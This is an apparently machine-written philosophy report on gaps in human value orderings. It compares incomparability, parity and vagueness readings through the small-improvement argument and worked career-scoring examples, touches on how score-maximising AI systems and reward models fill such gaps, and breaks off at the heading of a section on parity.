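# Incomparability, parity and vagueness: three readings of the gaps in human value orderings, and whether an AI may fill them

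## What a gap in a value ordering is, and what it means to complete one

A value ordering ranks options, such as careers, holidays or public policies, by how good they are. Human value orderings tend to have gaps. A gap is a pair of options where we are not prepared to say that either is better or that they are equally good. Philosophers have argued since the 1980s about what a gap is. The question now matters in practice because many AI systems choose by using a ranking with no gaps, which means that someone or something must have filled them.

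The standard example comes from Sartre's *Existentialism Is a Humanism* (1946). A pupil in wartime France, whose elder brother had died in the German offensive of 1940, wanted to avenge him by going to England to join the Free French. But his mother lived alone with him and for him, and his leaving would plunge her into despair. Sartre found nothing that settled the choice. Christian doctrine requires love of one's neighbour but doesn't rank a mother against fellow patriots. Kant's rule against treating people as means counts against both options. The pupil couldn't rely on his feelings either, since only staying would prove that he loved his mother enough to stay. Sartre told him, "You are free, therefore choose."

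In Sartre's story, the pupil also did not know whether he would ever reach the fighting. He might spend the war in a Spanish camp or filling in forms in an office. Philosophers who borrow the case usually remove this uncertainty. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, supposes that the student could predict exactly what he would contribute and how his mother would fare, and judges that the choice would still be hard. Most writers on the subject agree. A minority think that one option is better, or that the two are equal, and that we cannot find out which. Gaps can also occur in everyday choices. Wang's other example is a choice between a holiday in Lisbon, which is cheaper, and one in Barcelona, which has Gaudí.

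### Better, equally good, and complete

Accounts of value orderings usually start with a single relation, "at least as good as", and use it to define "better than" and "equally good". One option is better than another when it is at least as good as the other, but the other is not at least as good as it. Two options are equally good when each is at least as good as the other.

Theorists normally require this relation to be transitive and complete. Transitivity means that if x is at least as good as y, and y is at least as good as z, then x is at least as good as z. It follows that anything better than one of two equally good options is also better than the other. Joseph Raz's test for a gap, in which one option is slightly improved to see whether it is then better than the other, relies on this consequence. Completeness means that of any two options, at least one is at least as good as the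 other.

Completeness is hard to doubt for length or weight. Andersson and Herlitz observe in *Value Incommensurability* (2022) that if two things have a length, either one is longer or they are equally long. Gaps suggest that goodness may not be complete in the same way. They do not prove it, because a gap is a fact about what we are prepared to assert, and there might be more to goodness than that. But a gap does show that our settled comparisons, the ones we will stand behind, form an incomplete ordering.

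### Respects of comparison, and a quarrel over words

One thing is better than another only in some respect, called the covering consideration. In *Value Incomparability and Incommensurability*, Ruth Chang, the philosopher who has done most to develop one of the three theories of gaps, points out that the proverbial chalk and cheese are easy to compare for taste, and apples and oranges for preventing scurvy. Sartre's student can easily say which course would do more for his mother, but not which is the better thing to do. A gap is therefore relative to a covering consideration, and it may close when the consideration changes.

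Sometimes the consideration does not apply to the things being compared. The number four is neither tastier nor less tasty than beauty, but it would be odd to call that a hard choice. Chang calls such pairs noncomparable and sets them aside, because nobody has to choose between two things on a basis that does not apply to them.

Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, remarks that philosophers have used "incommensurable" for "a jumble of loosely related ideas". She calls two things incommensurable when no common unit measures the value of both, and incomparable when no positive comparative relation holds between them. A positive relation specifies how two things stand to each other ("better than"), as opposed to how they do not ("not better than"). Incommensurable things can be comparable. For example, no unit measures the value of both a new car and a donation to Oxfam,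 but the donation might still be morally better.

Others use the words differently. Raz, whose *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) shaped the modern debate, treats "incommensurable" and "incomparable" as synonyms. Andersson and Herlitz use "incommensurable" for every hard comparison, whatever explains it. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Incommensurable Values* used "incomparable" for concrete things and "incommensurable" for abstract values such as liberty. Since its revision in June 2025, the entry has called two concrete things incommensurable when neither is better and they are not equally good. A reader who misses these differences may see disagreements that don't exist and overlook ones that do.

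From here on, this report uses "gap" as the umbrella term instead of "incommensurable". "Incomparability" keeps Chang's sense, so calling a pair a gap reports a judgement, while calling it incomparable proposes a theory of that judgement. Much of the dispute depends on trichotomy, the thesis that if two things are comparable at all, then one is better or they are equally good. Many writers have built trichotomy into their definition of "incomparable". Chang objects that this settles by definition a question that should be open, namely whether there are other ways of being comparable.

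### Borderline cases and sharpenings

A word is vague when it has borderline cases. *Vagueness* (Varzi 2003) gives the example of "bald": Picasso was clearly bald, the Count of Monte Cristo clearly was not, and some people fall in between. Counting their hairs would not settle whether they are bald, because our use of the word does not set a cutoff number.

John Broome, the leading defender of the view that gaps are a kind of vagueness, adopts a well-known treatment of vague words in his chapter of Andersson and Herlitz's volume. It regards a vague word as a package of precise ones, called its sharpenings. One sharpening of "bald" might cover anyone with fewer than 10,000 hairs, and another anyone with fewer than 12,000. A sharpening is inadmissible if it gets a clear case wrong, for example by counting Picasso as not bald. A statement is definitely true when it is true on every admissible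 sharpening. A man with 11,000 hairs is bald on the second sharpening but not on the first, so neither "he is bald" nor "he is not bald" is definitely true. "Either he is bald or he is not" is definitely true, because it holds wherever the cut-off falls. Comparatives can be vague in the same way, and "better than" plausibly is.

### A gap with numbers in it

A small example makes the rest easier to follow. Take two careers, A and B, and score each out of ten on two criteria, say pay and interest. A scores (8, 4), so it is well paid and rather dull. B scores (4, 8). There is also A+, a slightly better version of A, which scores (8.2, 4.2). The covering consideration is goodness as a career, and it gives the first criterion a weight w and the second the remaining weight, 1 − w. The overall values are then:

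- A: 8w + 4(1 − w) = 4 + 4w
- B: 4w + 8(1 − w) = 8 − 4w
- A+: 8.2w + 4.2(1 − w) = 4.2 + 4w

No single weight is the obviously right one. Suppose that every w from 0.4 to 0.6 is admissible and no other is, and count a comparison as settled when it holds at every admissible weight. (The sharp ends of the range are a convenience. Real people's hesitation does not stop at a decimal place.)

At w = 0.4, B beats A by 6.4 to 5.6, and at w = 0.6 the scores are reversed. A beats B only when w is above 0.5. Some admissible weights are above 0.5 and others are below it, so the ordering has a gap between A and B. A+ scores 0.2 more than A at every weight, so it ranks above A. But A+ beats B only when w is above 0.475, and the admissible weights fall on both sides of that value too, so there is also a gap between A+ and B.

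Conflict between criteria does not by itself create a gap. A career scoring (2, 9) is more interesting than B, yet B beats it at every weight above a third, which includes every admissible weight. In Wang's starker example, preventing the Holocaust and eating a piece of cake serve different ends, but nobody finds the choice between them hard. Gaps also have a size. Adding 0.2 to both of A's scores leaves the gap with B open, while adding more than 0.8 to both closes it.

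### Completing the ordering

A completion is a ranking that keeps every settled comparison and adds a verdict for each gap. Three options can be strictly ranked in six ways. Three of these rankings put A above A+, which contradicts the settled comparison, so the other three are the strict completions.

| Completion, best first | Weights that give it |
|---|---|
| B, A+, A | 0.4 up to 0.475 |
| A+, B, A | between 0.475 and 0.5 |
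| A+, A, B | above 0.5, up to 0.6 |

Allowing ties adds two completions, because A+ ties with B at a weight of exactly 0.475 and A ties with B at exactly 0.5. The middle row is the only strict completion in which the small improvement changes how the career compares with B, and it requires a weight between 0.475 and 0.5.

The two gaps are not independent. Anyone who ranks A above B must also rank A+ above B, because A+ is better than A. To complete an ordering in general, one fills a gap in either direction, adds whatever rankings transitivity then forces, and moves on to the next remaining gap. Edward Szpilrajn proved in 1930 that this procedure never leads to a contradiction and that every partial order (a transitive ranking without ties that may leave some pairs unranked) has a completion that ranks every pair. For infinitely many options, the proof needs a form of the axiom of choice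 and shows that a completion exists without showing how to find one. The result extends to rankings with ties, and *Order Extension and Szpilrajn's Theorem* (Zeller and Stevens, 2025) gives a computer-checked proof of that version.

So a gap never makes a complete ranking impossible, but the theorem doesn't single out any one completion. Andrikopoulos reports a stronger result by Dushnik and Miller: every strict partial order consists of exactly the comparisons that all its strict completions share. The three rankings in the table agree only that A+ is above A, which is the comparison we started with. For any gap between two items, some completion ranks the first higher and another ranks the second higher. Anyone who prefers one completion must therefore base that preference on something other than the settled comparisons.

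The range of weights does not show which ranking is best supported, because the share of the range each ranking takes up depends on how we measure the weights. The ranking A+, A, B takes up half of the range from 0.4 to 0.6, more than either rival. If we instead measure how many times as much the second criterion counts as the first, the same weights run from two thirds to one and a half. On that scale, the ranking A+, A, B takes up 40 per cent of the range, and B, A+, A takes up about 47 per cent.

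A completion need not even correspond to a single weight. Suppose there are two more careers: A−, which scores one point below A on both criteria, and B−, which scores one point below B on both. A and B are each better than both A− and B− at every admissible weight, but there is a gap between A− and B−. A completion may then rank A above B but B− above A−. This respects every settled comparison, yet no single weight produces it, since any weight that favours A over B favours A− over B− by the same margin. Requiring a completion to keep every settled comparison therefore still allows some arbitrary rankings.

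An AI that maximises a single score has already completed the ordering, because any two scores are either equal or one is larger. This holds even for pairs that fall in a gap. With w at 0.55, the ranking is A+, A, B; with w at 0.45, it is B, A+, A. Wang describes self-driving cars that choose a path by a weighted sum of safety, comfort, progress and other aims. Engineers set the weights through test scenarios, and no one claims that the result is a defensible ethical judgement about risk.

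Sometimes the machine learns the score from people instead. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) point out in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* that annotators comparing two of a language model's answers usually have to pick one, and cannot say that they find the two incomparable. The reward model, which learns to predict their choices, thus acquires a complete ordering from people who may not have had one.

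### Three readings

Whether such a machine has overstepped depends on which relation, if any, held between A and B before it filled the gap. On Raz's incomparability reading, no positive comparative relation holds between A and B as careers, so any verdict asserts a relation that is missing. On Chang's parity reading, A and B are comparable, but they are on a par, which is a fourth relation distinct from better, worse and equally good. On Broome's vagueness reading, the admissible weights are sharpenings of "better career", and one of the three ordinary relations holds on each sharpening. Because it is not the same relation on all of them, it is unsettled which one holds.

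## The small-improvement argument, step by step

None of the three readings explains a gap in the simplest way, by treating the two options as equally good, in which case tossing a coin would serve as well as further thought. The main reason is the small-improvement argument, which starts from our reaction to a slightly better version of one option and concludes that the two originals were not equally good.

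### The premises and the principle behind them

Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, applies the argument to a career as a corporate lawyer and a career as a philosopher, with enough detail to make it plausible that neither is the better career. Now add $1,000 to the lawyer's salary. The new legal career improves on the old one, but it doesn't seem to have overtaken the philosopher's. If A is the original legal career, A+ the one with the higher salary and B the philosopher's, the premises are:

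1. Neither A nor B is better than the other.
2. A+ is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.

Suppose that A and B are equally good. A+ is better than A (premise 2), and anything better than one of two equally good things is also better than the other, so A+ is better than B. This contradicts premise 3, so A and B are not equally good. A is also neither better nor worse than B (premise 1), so none of the three ordinary relations holds between them.

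When two options are truly equal, by contrast, a small improvement to one makes it better than the other. Two ten-pound notes are equally good as money, so adding a penny to one makes the choice easy.

Stephen Schiffer and Richard Warner doubted premise 2. They suggested to Chang that the extra money makes A+ better as a legal career rather than better as a career, so the covering consideration changes halfway through the argument. Chang answers by narrowing the consideration from the start. If we compare a job in public interest law with one in corporate law purely as legal careers, an extra $1,000 for the first may still not make it the better one.

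Besides the premises, the derivation uses one principle: if one option is better than a second, and the second is equal to a third, then the first is better than the third. Decision theorists call this PI-transitivity, after "preference" and "indifference". Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2024) proved in *Small amendment arguments* that, for any three options that fit the premises, A and B are unranked if and only if PI-transitivity holds among the three.

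They also found that a weaker result follows if we require only that a chain of "at least as good as" comparisons never leads from an option to something strictly better than it. A and B might then still be equally good, but if they are, A+ and B are unranked. So the ordering is incomplete somewhere among the three options, though we can't tell where.

Raleigh, in *The Argument From Small Improvement is a Red Herring*, reverses the argument by using its dependence on PI-transitivity. He keeps the three premises but assumes completeness. Since neither A nor B is better, completeness makes them equally good. A+ is better than A but not better than B, so PI-transitivity fails. Both arguments are valid, and Raleigh concludes that we have to choose between completeness and transitivity on other grounds.

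Those grounds are contested. Defenders of transitivity usually argue that a person with intransitive preferences will accept a series of trades that leaves them poorer, and the usual reply is that a person who sees this coming can refuse to trade. Raleigh also cites a 2016 study by Michael Messerli and Kevin Reuter suggesting that a significant majority of people would violate transitivity in hard cases. Messerli and Reuter also argued that the small-improvement argument doesn't need transitivity, because once we have supposed A and B equal, we can substitute A for B by logic alone. But equally good things need not be identical, as Raleigh points out, and permission to swap them in comparisons already entails PI-transitivity.

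Raleigh leans weakly towards keeping transitivity. Anyone who wants to complete an ordering has a further reason to keep it, because a completion is a transitive ranking, and saving completeness by giving up transitivity does not produce one.

### From a test for indifference to Raz's mark

The idea began as a test for indifference. Leonard Savage remarked in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) that if a person is indifferent between two acts, an arbitrarily small bonus attached to one of them should decide the choice. Two years later the psychologist R. Duncan Luce pointed out that a drinker who can't taste one extra grain of sugar may be indifferent between each cup of coffee and the next in a long series, but not between the first cup and the last. Raleigh counts Luce among the critics of transitivity.

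Chang distinguishes her cases from those in which a difference is too small to notice. One cup may be sweeter than the next, for example, even though the drinker can't taste it. In her cases the options differ in obvious ways, and people still judge that neither is better.

The argument first appeared in Ronald de Sousa's "The Good and the True" (1974). His example is a woman who weighs her virtue against money. She seems indifferent between her virtue and $1,000, and also between her virtue and $1,500, though she prefers $1,500 to $1,000. If this were indifference, it would not be transitive. De Sousa preferred to say that the alternatives are incomparable.

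His version concerned a person's preferences, and later writers extended the argument to value and obligation. Derek Parfit used it in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) to support the idea that some comparisons are only rough, and he credited conversations with Ronald Dworkin and Amartya Sen. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong applied it in *Moral Dilemmas* (1988) to the strength of conflicting moral requirements.

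Raz gave the argument its most influential form in 1986. On his test, two valuable options are incommensurable if neither is better than the other and there is, or could be, another option that is better than one of them but not better than the other. As Andersson and Herlitz report, he called this the "mark of incommensurability". The words "or could be" make the test widely usable, because the improved option doesn't have to exist. A person choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist, Raz's example, can imagine a slightly better legal career.

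Raz holds that options that bear the mark are incomparable. But the argument shows only that neither option is better and that they are not equally good. Incomparability follows only if trichotomy is true. Chang accepts the argument's conclusion but rejects trichotomy. She asks us to imagine someone who recognises only "better" and "worse", and who therefore calls any two equally good things incomparable. That person has overlooked a relation, and someone who recognises only three relations may have made the same mistake.

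The comparison shows that whether a fourth relation exists is a substantive question, but it gives no reason to believe that one does. Chang argues for one separately with the chaining argument, which is meant to show that some pairs with Raz's mark are comparable. The small-improvement argument supports Raz and Chang equally, because it rules out equality but not incomparability or parity.

### Perhaps one option is better and we can't tell

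Donald Regan objected to Raz in 1989 that the premises are too strong, and Christopher Gowans made a similar objection to Sinnott-Armstrong in 1994. Very different things are hard to compare, so a careful person may be able to conclude only that they are unsure which relation holds between the two careers.

Suppose one of the ordinary relations does hold. If B is slightly better than A, premise 1 is false. If A is slightly better than B, premises 1 and 3 are false, since A+ is better still. If A and B are equal, premise 3 is false. In each case, a person who didn't know which relation held could find all three premises plausible. Our reluctance to rank A+ above B would then be a sign of ignorance, and nothing would follow about the careers themselves.

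Chang thinks this objection is powerful, and in 2002 she knew of no adequate answer to it from defenders of incomparability. Her first reply uses a case with little room for ignorance. Someone tastes a sharp, full-bodied coffee and a soothing jasmine tea, and judges that neither tastes better to them. A slightly more fragrant jasmine would taste better than the first one, but not better than the coffee. The drinker seems to know everything relevant, and a person has first-person authority over how things taste to them. A sceptic would have to say that one of the drinks does taste better to this person, or that the two taste exactly equally good, and that the person can never find out which of these is true.

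Jeff McMahan raised the problem that the drinker's memory of the coffee's taste is fading by the time they turn to the tea, and reported having had this trouble with whiskies. Chang replaces the drinks with two dresses, one blue and one red, which a person can see side by side while deciding which they like better.

In these examples, it is hard to believe that one option is better without our knowing it. If the argument works even once, some pairs stand in none of the three relations, and that is all Chang needs for her next step. But a sceptic can accept the argument for the drinks and the dresses and still reject it everywhere else. Nobody has first-person authority over which career is better, which of two distributions of goods is more just, or what Sartre's student should do.

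Chang's example of such a case is an appointments committee comparing two philosophers, Aye and Bea, on the talent shown in their writings to date. The members have read the work closely, argued about it, and collected opinions from around the world. They conclude that neither shows more talent. Chang says their inquiry has given them positive evidence that neither is better, rather than just a lack of evidence that one is, so they are not reporting uncertainty. A sceptic must say that they, and a great many careful people in similar positions, are mistaken. Chang thinks the sceptic must then explain why we go wrong so regularly.

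We would also expect a long and fruitless search for a winner if the contest were very close, and a committee might well report its failure by saying that neither candidate was better. Chang's reply gives some support to premise 1, but it doesn't rule out a very close contest, and the support is weaker for Aye and Bea than for the coffee and tea.

Her last reply avoids verdicts on particular pairs. Take a series of legal careers that differ only in salary, each paying a dollar more than the one before. The lowest-paid careers are worse than the philosopher's, and the highest-paid are better. Chang finds it plausible that a single dollar can't take a career from worse to better. If so, some career in between, X, is neither worse nor better than the philosopher's. If X were exactly as good, X plus fifty cents would be better than the philosopher's career and X minus fifty cents would be worse.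 Those two careers are only a dollar apart, so a single dollar would take a career from worse to better, contrary to the premise. Hence X is not equally good either.

This version doesn't require us to know which career X is, so ignorance about particular careers is no objection to it. But it does require the general claim about a dollar, which resembles the more familiar claim that losing a single hair can't make a man bald. Applied repeatedly, the claim about hairs absurdly implies that a man with no hair isn't bald. Chang notes that her claim is more modest, since she denies only that one dollar can take a career from worse to better and accepts that many dollars can. She admits, however, that the argument's appeal might still come from the vagueness of "better".

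### Perhaps the most we can say is "not definitely better"

A comparison can be vague even when all the facts are known, just as counting hairs doesn't settle a borderline case of baldness. A drinker could know exactly how the coffee and the tea taste, and it could still be unsettled whether one "tastes better" than the other. The second objection therefore applies even to the cases that give Chang her strongest reply to the first.

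In terms of definite truth, the objection is that our evidence is too weak to support the premises. We can see that A is not definitely better than B, but premise 1 is the stronger claim that A is not better than B. The difference is easy to miss because "it's not better" can mean either in ordinary speech.

In the example of careers scored on pay and interest, we can treat each admissible weight from 0.4 to 0.6 as one sharpening of "better career" and check which sharpenings make each part of the premises true.

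| Statement | Weights at which it is true |
|---|---|
| A is not better than B | 0.4 to 0.5 |
| B is not better than A | 0.5 to 0.6 |
| A+ is better than A | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| A+ is not better than B | 0.4 to 0.475 |

The first two statements are both true only at a weight of 0.5, where A and B each score 6. At that weight A+ scores 6.2 and beats B, so the last statement is false. Each statement is true at some admissible weight, but no weight makes all four true. On the vagueness reading, the premises are therefore definitely false taken together, though none is definitely false on its own. The argument may be so persuasive because we consider the premises one at a time, and none of them is a clear mistake.

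We can weaken the premises to the claims that A is not definitely better than B, B is not definitely better than A, A+ is definitely better than A, and A+ is not definitely better than B. All four are true in the example. They imply that A and B are not definitely equally good, which is also true, since A and B tie at only one weight. But they don't imply that none of the three relations holds. Each admissible weight gives one of the complete and transitive rankings already listed, so the weakened premises are compatible with both completeness and transitivity.

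The scores don't determine which version of the premises we may use. Suppose "better" means "ahead at every admissible weight" and "equally good" means "tied at every admissible weight". Then neither A nor B is better than the other, and A+ is better than A but not better than B. All the original premises are true, and so is the conclusion, because A and B are not tied at every weight. The argument is therefore sound if the weights jointly fix a single meaning of "better", but unsound if each weight gives a separate admissible meaning.

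Espinoza (2008) claimed in *The small improvement argument* that the argument can't establish incomparability in the strict sense, because it fails to distinguish incomparability from the indeterminacy that may arise when "better than", "worse than" and "equally as good as" are vague. In a 2013 reply, Johan Gustafsson agreed that the argument fails because of indeterminacy, but he thought Espinoza needed to support this with more than the mere possibility of evaluative indeterminacy. Gustafsson's own objection was that comparisons used in the argument might themselves be indeterminate.

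Gustafsson's version is better. Vagueness somewhere in our talk about value doesn't cast doubt on a premise about these two careers, just as the vagueness of "bald" doesn't cast doubt on the statement that a man with a full head of hair isn't bald. A critic has to make it credible that "A is not better than B" is itself unsettled. Gaps like those in the table make this credible, since reasonable ways of weighing pay against interest give opposite verdicts. Chang disagrees, because she thinks our evidence in such cases favours "not better" outright. Broome argues independently, from what he calls the collapsing principle, that gaps must be cases of vagueness. For epistemicists, who hold that even vague words have exact boundaries that we can't know, this second objection reduces to the first.

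Gustafsson and Espinoza also criticized the version of the argument about rational preference. They claimed in 2010 that its two main premises conflict, so nobody should accept both. Erik Carlson replied in *The Small-Improvement Argument Rescued* (2011) that changing one premise removes the conflict. Such a change may make the argument consistent again, but its defender must still show that the premises about "better" are true, not merely "not definitely false".

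### What remains if an objection succeeds

If Regan is right, the small-improvement argument shows only a limit on what we know. A is better than B, worse than B, or equally good, and if the same is true of every pair, there is exactly one correct way to complete the ordering. A person or machine that fills the gap may get it wrong, and further inquiry might in principle correct the mistake.

If the indeterminacy objection succeeds, none of the three relations definitely holds, and there is no hidden fact about the pair to discover. Ranking A above B would then go beyond what is settled, but it would not be definitely false.

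If both objections fail, none of the three relations holds between A and B, so a completion that ranks A above B is false, whether the two are incomparable or on a par.

If we keep PI-transitivity, A and A+ can't both be exactly as good as B, because A+ is better than A. Neither objection affects this result. In a series of slightly better and slightly worse legal careers, at most one can be exactly as good as the philosopher's. Yet a gap usually persists across a range of small changes, as it did with the scored careers, and equality could explain it at only one point in that range. If a ranking recorded every gap as a tie, it would have to score A and A+ the same as B while scoring A+ above A, which is impossible.

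## Incomparability: no comparison holds

If neither of two careers is better and they are not equally good, the most direct conclusion, which Raz and other incomparabilists draw, is that they don't compare. Chang opposes this view but gives the most exact statement of it: two items are incomparable with respect to a covering consideration if it is false that any positive, basic, binary value relation holds between them. A binary relation links just two items. A relation is basic if it belongs to a set that exhausts the ways in which two things can compare. If trichotomy is false, that set contains more than "better", "worse" and "equally good", and an incomparabilist has to rule out the other relations too.

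The definition of incomparability also requires every positive comparison between A and B to be false, including "A is better than B". On the vagueness reading, that claim may be neither true nor false.

Noncomparability is a different kind of failure, in which the covering consideration doesn't apply at all. Goodness as a career applies to both law and philosophy, but an incomparabilist thinks the comparison still fails.

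### Why value pluralists accept it

Value pluralists believe there are several basic values, which don't reduce to one another or to some other single value. Andersson and Herlitz trace the modern debate to Isaiah Berlin's 1958 lecture "Two Concepts of Liberty", which suggested that different kinds of liberty might conflict as absolute and incommensurable values. Bernard Williams later distinguished several things such a claim could mean. The mildest is that no single currency measures every value, and the most drastic is that no conflict of values has a rational solution.

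Pluralism makes incomparability easier to believe. If pay and interest mattered only as sources of happiness, we could ask which career would bring more of it, but if each matters in its own right, it is less clear what would make one career better overall, though something still might. Chang points out that the happiness of achieving a lifelong goal may well contribute more to a life than the pleasure of a lukewarm cup of coffee, even if happiness and gustatory pleasure are incomparable in the abstract. So a difference in kind between two values isn't enough to make every pair of options that have those values incomparable.

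Incomparability does not require pluralism either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a single value such as pleasure might vary in quality as well as quantity, and differences in quality could produce incomparability. The entry also reports James Griffin's warning about the sense of loss that accompanies many choices, which is poor evidence that the options were incomparable. Someone who takes two scoops of vanilla ice cream over one of chocolate may feel that they have given up something irreplaceable, even if they clearly prefer vanilla.

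### Friendship and money

Another of Raz's arguments starts from what it takes to be a friend. Most people would refuse money to end a friendship, and would be indignant at the suggestion that they might accept. Yet many of them would move far away for a better-paid job, knowing that a friendship would suffer. Raz explains the difference by saying that a direct exchange symbolises a lack of respect for the friendship. He thinks social conventions make the refusal and the indignation part of friendship.

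Chang (2001), in *Against Constitutive Incommensurability or Buying and Selling Friends*, reconstructs the rest of Raz's argument as an argument by elimination. These responses must rest on some belief about how friendship and money compare. Believing that friendship is worse than money, or only equally good, wouldn't support such high regard for it. Believing that friendship is better would, but then people should be glad to buy friends, and they refuse to do that too. That leaves the belief that the two are incomparable. According to Raz, only people who hold this belief are capable of having friends.

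This makes incomparability "constitutive" of friendship. Raz says that people who care more about money than about friends aren't mistaken, but they can't have friends. Friendship and money may therefore be incomparable for one person and comparable for another, and Raz recognises no neutral standpoint from which to say who is right.

Chang finds it hard to believe that judging a friendship to be worth more than a dollar could disqualify anyone from being a friend. She adds that incomparability is symmetrical. If friendship is incomparable with money, money is just as incomparable with friendship, so believing that they are incomparable can't express a special regard for friendship. When people call a great pianist's performance "incomparable", they mean that it is vastly better than other performances. Chang suspects that Raz's argument gets its appeal from this second sense of the word.

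A ranking could also explain why people refuse both to trade a friendship for money and to trade money for a friendship. Someone might rank avoiding a direct exchange first, having the friendship second and having the money third. Raz accepts that this ranking would produce the same choices, but denies that people value friendship and money this way.

Chang suggests that a good friendship is "emphatically better" than a sum of money, meaning better than that sum and any larger one. This doesn't hold for every friendship. A distant and slightly awkward friendship with the local butcher might be worth less than a million dollars.

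The symmetry objection seems to me the strongest. Even if Raz's argument were sound, it would explain few gaps, because nobody is indignant when a lawyer considers becoming a clarinettist. Friendship and money may not even form a gap, since many people would readily say friendship is better.

### Anderson's three conditions

Elizabeth Anderson derives incomparability from a pragmatic theory of value, on which calling something good means, roughly, that it is rational to value it. She holds that a comparative judgement has a truth value only if it serves some practical function. So if we have no good reason to compare the overall values of two goods, they are incomparable. She describes three conditions under which we have no such reason:

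- The comparison is boring or pointless, like a ranking of every work of art by its merit.
- It makes sense to leave room for whims and moods, as on a free Sunday afternoon.
- The goods play such different roles in deliberation that comparing them head to head is incoherent. Someone who can save their dying mother only by giving up a friendship asks what they owe to each, rather than which has more value.

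Chang replies that an apparently pointless comparison can become useful. The judge of a youth art contest, for example, may have to compare a piece of doggerel with some subway graffiti. Someone who is free to choose a dessert on a whim may also have a reason to compare the desserts, perhaps for nutrition. As for the mother and the friend, Chang thinks Anderson wrongly assumes either that comparing goods requires a common unit or that it commits us to maximising some quantity.

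The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also notes that incomparability requires "A is better than B" to be false, whereas a pointless comparison may have no truth value. It therefore suggests calling Anderson's view "constitutive indeterminacy". Her first two conditions also miss the gaps that matter most to us, because a person choosing between two careers has good reason to compare them.

Without these arguments, the reading depends mainly on the small-improvement argument together with trichotomy, the target of Chang's chaining argument.

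### The shape of the ordering

An incomparabilist usually treats "better than" as a strict partial order, like the ordering of careers scored on pay and interest. In that example, one career counts as better than another only if it has a higher value at every admissible weight on pay, from 0.4 to 0.6. Each career's value changes linearly with the weight, so we need to check only the two ends of the range.

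| Career | Value at weight 0.4 | Value at weight 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5.6 | 6.4 |
| A+ | 5.8 | 6.6 |
| B | 6.4 | 5.6 |

Each career here has two numbers, and one career is better than another only when both of its numbers are higher. A+ is better than A, but B has a higher first number and a lower second number than both, so no comparison holds between B and either of them. Pairs of numbers represent this ordering exactly, but single scores can't, because any two scores are either equal or one is higher.

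On the incomparability reading, no comparison holds between B and either A or A+. The only fact about how these three careers compare is that A+ is better than A, and further research would find no others. Any ranking that places B among them is therefore false as a claim about their value. Whether someone may adopt such a ranking arbitrarily in order to act is a separate question.

### Choosing when nothing is best

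The main objection to incomparability concerns choice. Many philosophers think that choosing an option is justified only if it is optimal in the economists' sense, meaning at least as good as every alternative. If A and B are incomparable, neither is at least as good as the other, so on this view choosing either is unjustified. If incomparability is common, reason cannot justify much of what we do.

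The usual reply is that this standard is too high. Sen (1997), in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, stresses that people may have to choose whether or not they have finished judging, which he calls "decisional inescapability". Sartre's pupil couldn't postpone his decision until patriotism and filial duty had been ranked. Sen's alternative is to require only a maximal option, meaning one than which no available option is better. Suppose that all three careers are on offer:

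| Career | At least as good as both others? | Worse than another? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A+ | No, incomparable with B | No | Maximal, not best |
| B | No, incomparable with A and A+ | No | Maximal, not best |
| A | No, worse than A+ | Yes, A+ | Neither |

No career is best, but two are maximal. By the maximality standard, choosing A would still be a mistake while A+ is available, though A would become maximal if A+ were withdrawn. Every best option is maximal, and an option can be maximal without being best only when the ordering is incomplete.

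A finite set of options always contains a maximal one. If a person starts with any option and keeps moving to a better one while there is one, transitivity prevents a return to an earlier option, so the process must stop. A person who aims only for a maximal option will therefore always find something to choose.

Boot (2017) reports that Raz considers incomparable options pervasive, but Raz also holds that a choice between them can be justified. If we have good reasons for each option and neither set of reasons defeats the other, he thinks we may act on either.

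Chang answers that being maximal is not enough. "Not worse" is not a positive relation. One option may be not worse than another because the two are equally good, or because they don't compare at all. When options are equally good, we have sufficient reason to choose either and can rationally toss a coin. Chang, following Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser, calls this picking. When options are incomparable, she thinks we have neither most reason to choose one nor sufficient reason to pick either. We can only "plump" for one, an arbitrary selection outside practical reason.

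She suspects that maximality appeals to us because we confuse practical reason with narrower systems of rules. The law doesn't regulate how often we brush our teeth, so brushing two or three times a day is legally justified by default. Practical reason covers every intentional action, so no action is practically justified by default.

The analogy seems weak to me. The law gives us no reason to prefer either brushing routine, but a person has strong reasons for taking A+ and strong reasons for taking B. Those reasons also rule out A. They don't settle the choice between A+ and B, but exactly balanced reasons don't settle a choice either, and Chang accepts a coin toss between equals. Someone who chose B could say that they had good reasons for it and that nothing better was available. That looks like a justification, though not a reason for taking B rather than A+. Maximality is harder to defend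 for lotteries and sequences of choices, where the objections include an argument from dominance against incomplete orderings.

Raz also has an account of how people choose between incomparable options. Suppose a pear and a banana are incomparable as desserts. He argues that wanting the pear doesn't count towards the comparison, but can still make it rational to choose the pear. Chang (2017), in *Hard Choices*, replies that if the want is relevant, we should have counted it from the start, and the pear may be better. If it is irrelevant, bringing it in changes which choice we face. This is a good objection to the claim that wanting the pear gives us most reason to take it, but it doesn't show that taking either fruit would be unjustified.

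### Do incomparable options feel like close calls?

Even if choices between incomparable options can be justified, the reading has to fit our experience of them. A person torn between two jobs may feel that they are close in value, and say that the difference is small or that the jobs are about equally good. In *Hard Choices*, Chang describes two incomparable items as having no evaluative difference at all, which is not the same as a difference of zero. If that is right, they can't be close in value or far apart. Chang (2012), in *Are Hard Choices Cases of Incomparability?*, also objects that incomparabilism commits us to an implausible error theory, on which our experience of hard choices is systematically misleading.

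An incomparabilist can explain part of the feeling by considering slightly different options. Take two new careers, scoring (6.5, 5.5) and (5.5, 6.5). At a weight of 0.4 they are worth 5.9 and 6.1, and at 0.6 the values are reversed, so they are incomparable. But adding anything over 0.2 to both scores of either career would make it better than the other. With A and B, the addition has to exceed 0.8. The new pair naturally feels closer because a much smaller change would settle the choice.

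This explains our hesitation without implying that the two careers are about equally good. An incomparabilist has to reject "about as good" even for the closer pair, because it is a positive comparison. Rejecting it is not a serious problem in the case of Sartre's pupil, who had no reason to think that going to England and staying with his mother were nearly equal in value. It is a bigger problem for the appointments committee comparing Aye and Bea, whose members might well want to say that the two philosophers are of a similar standard.

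## Parity: Chang's fourth relation and the models built for it

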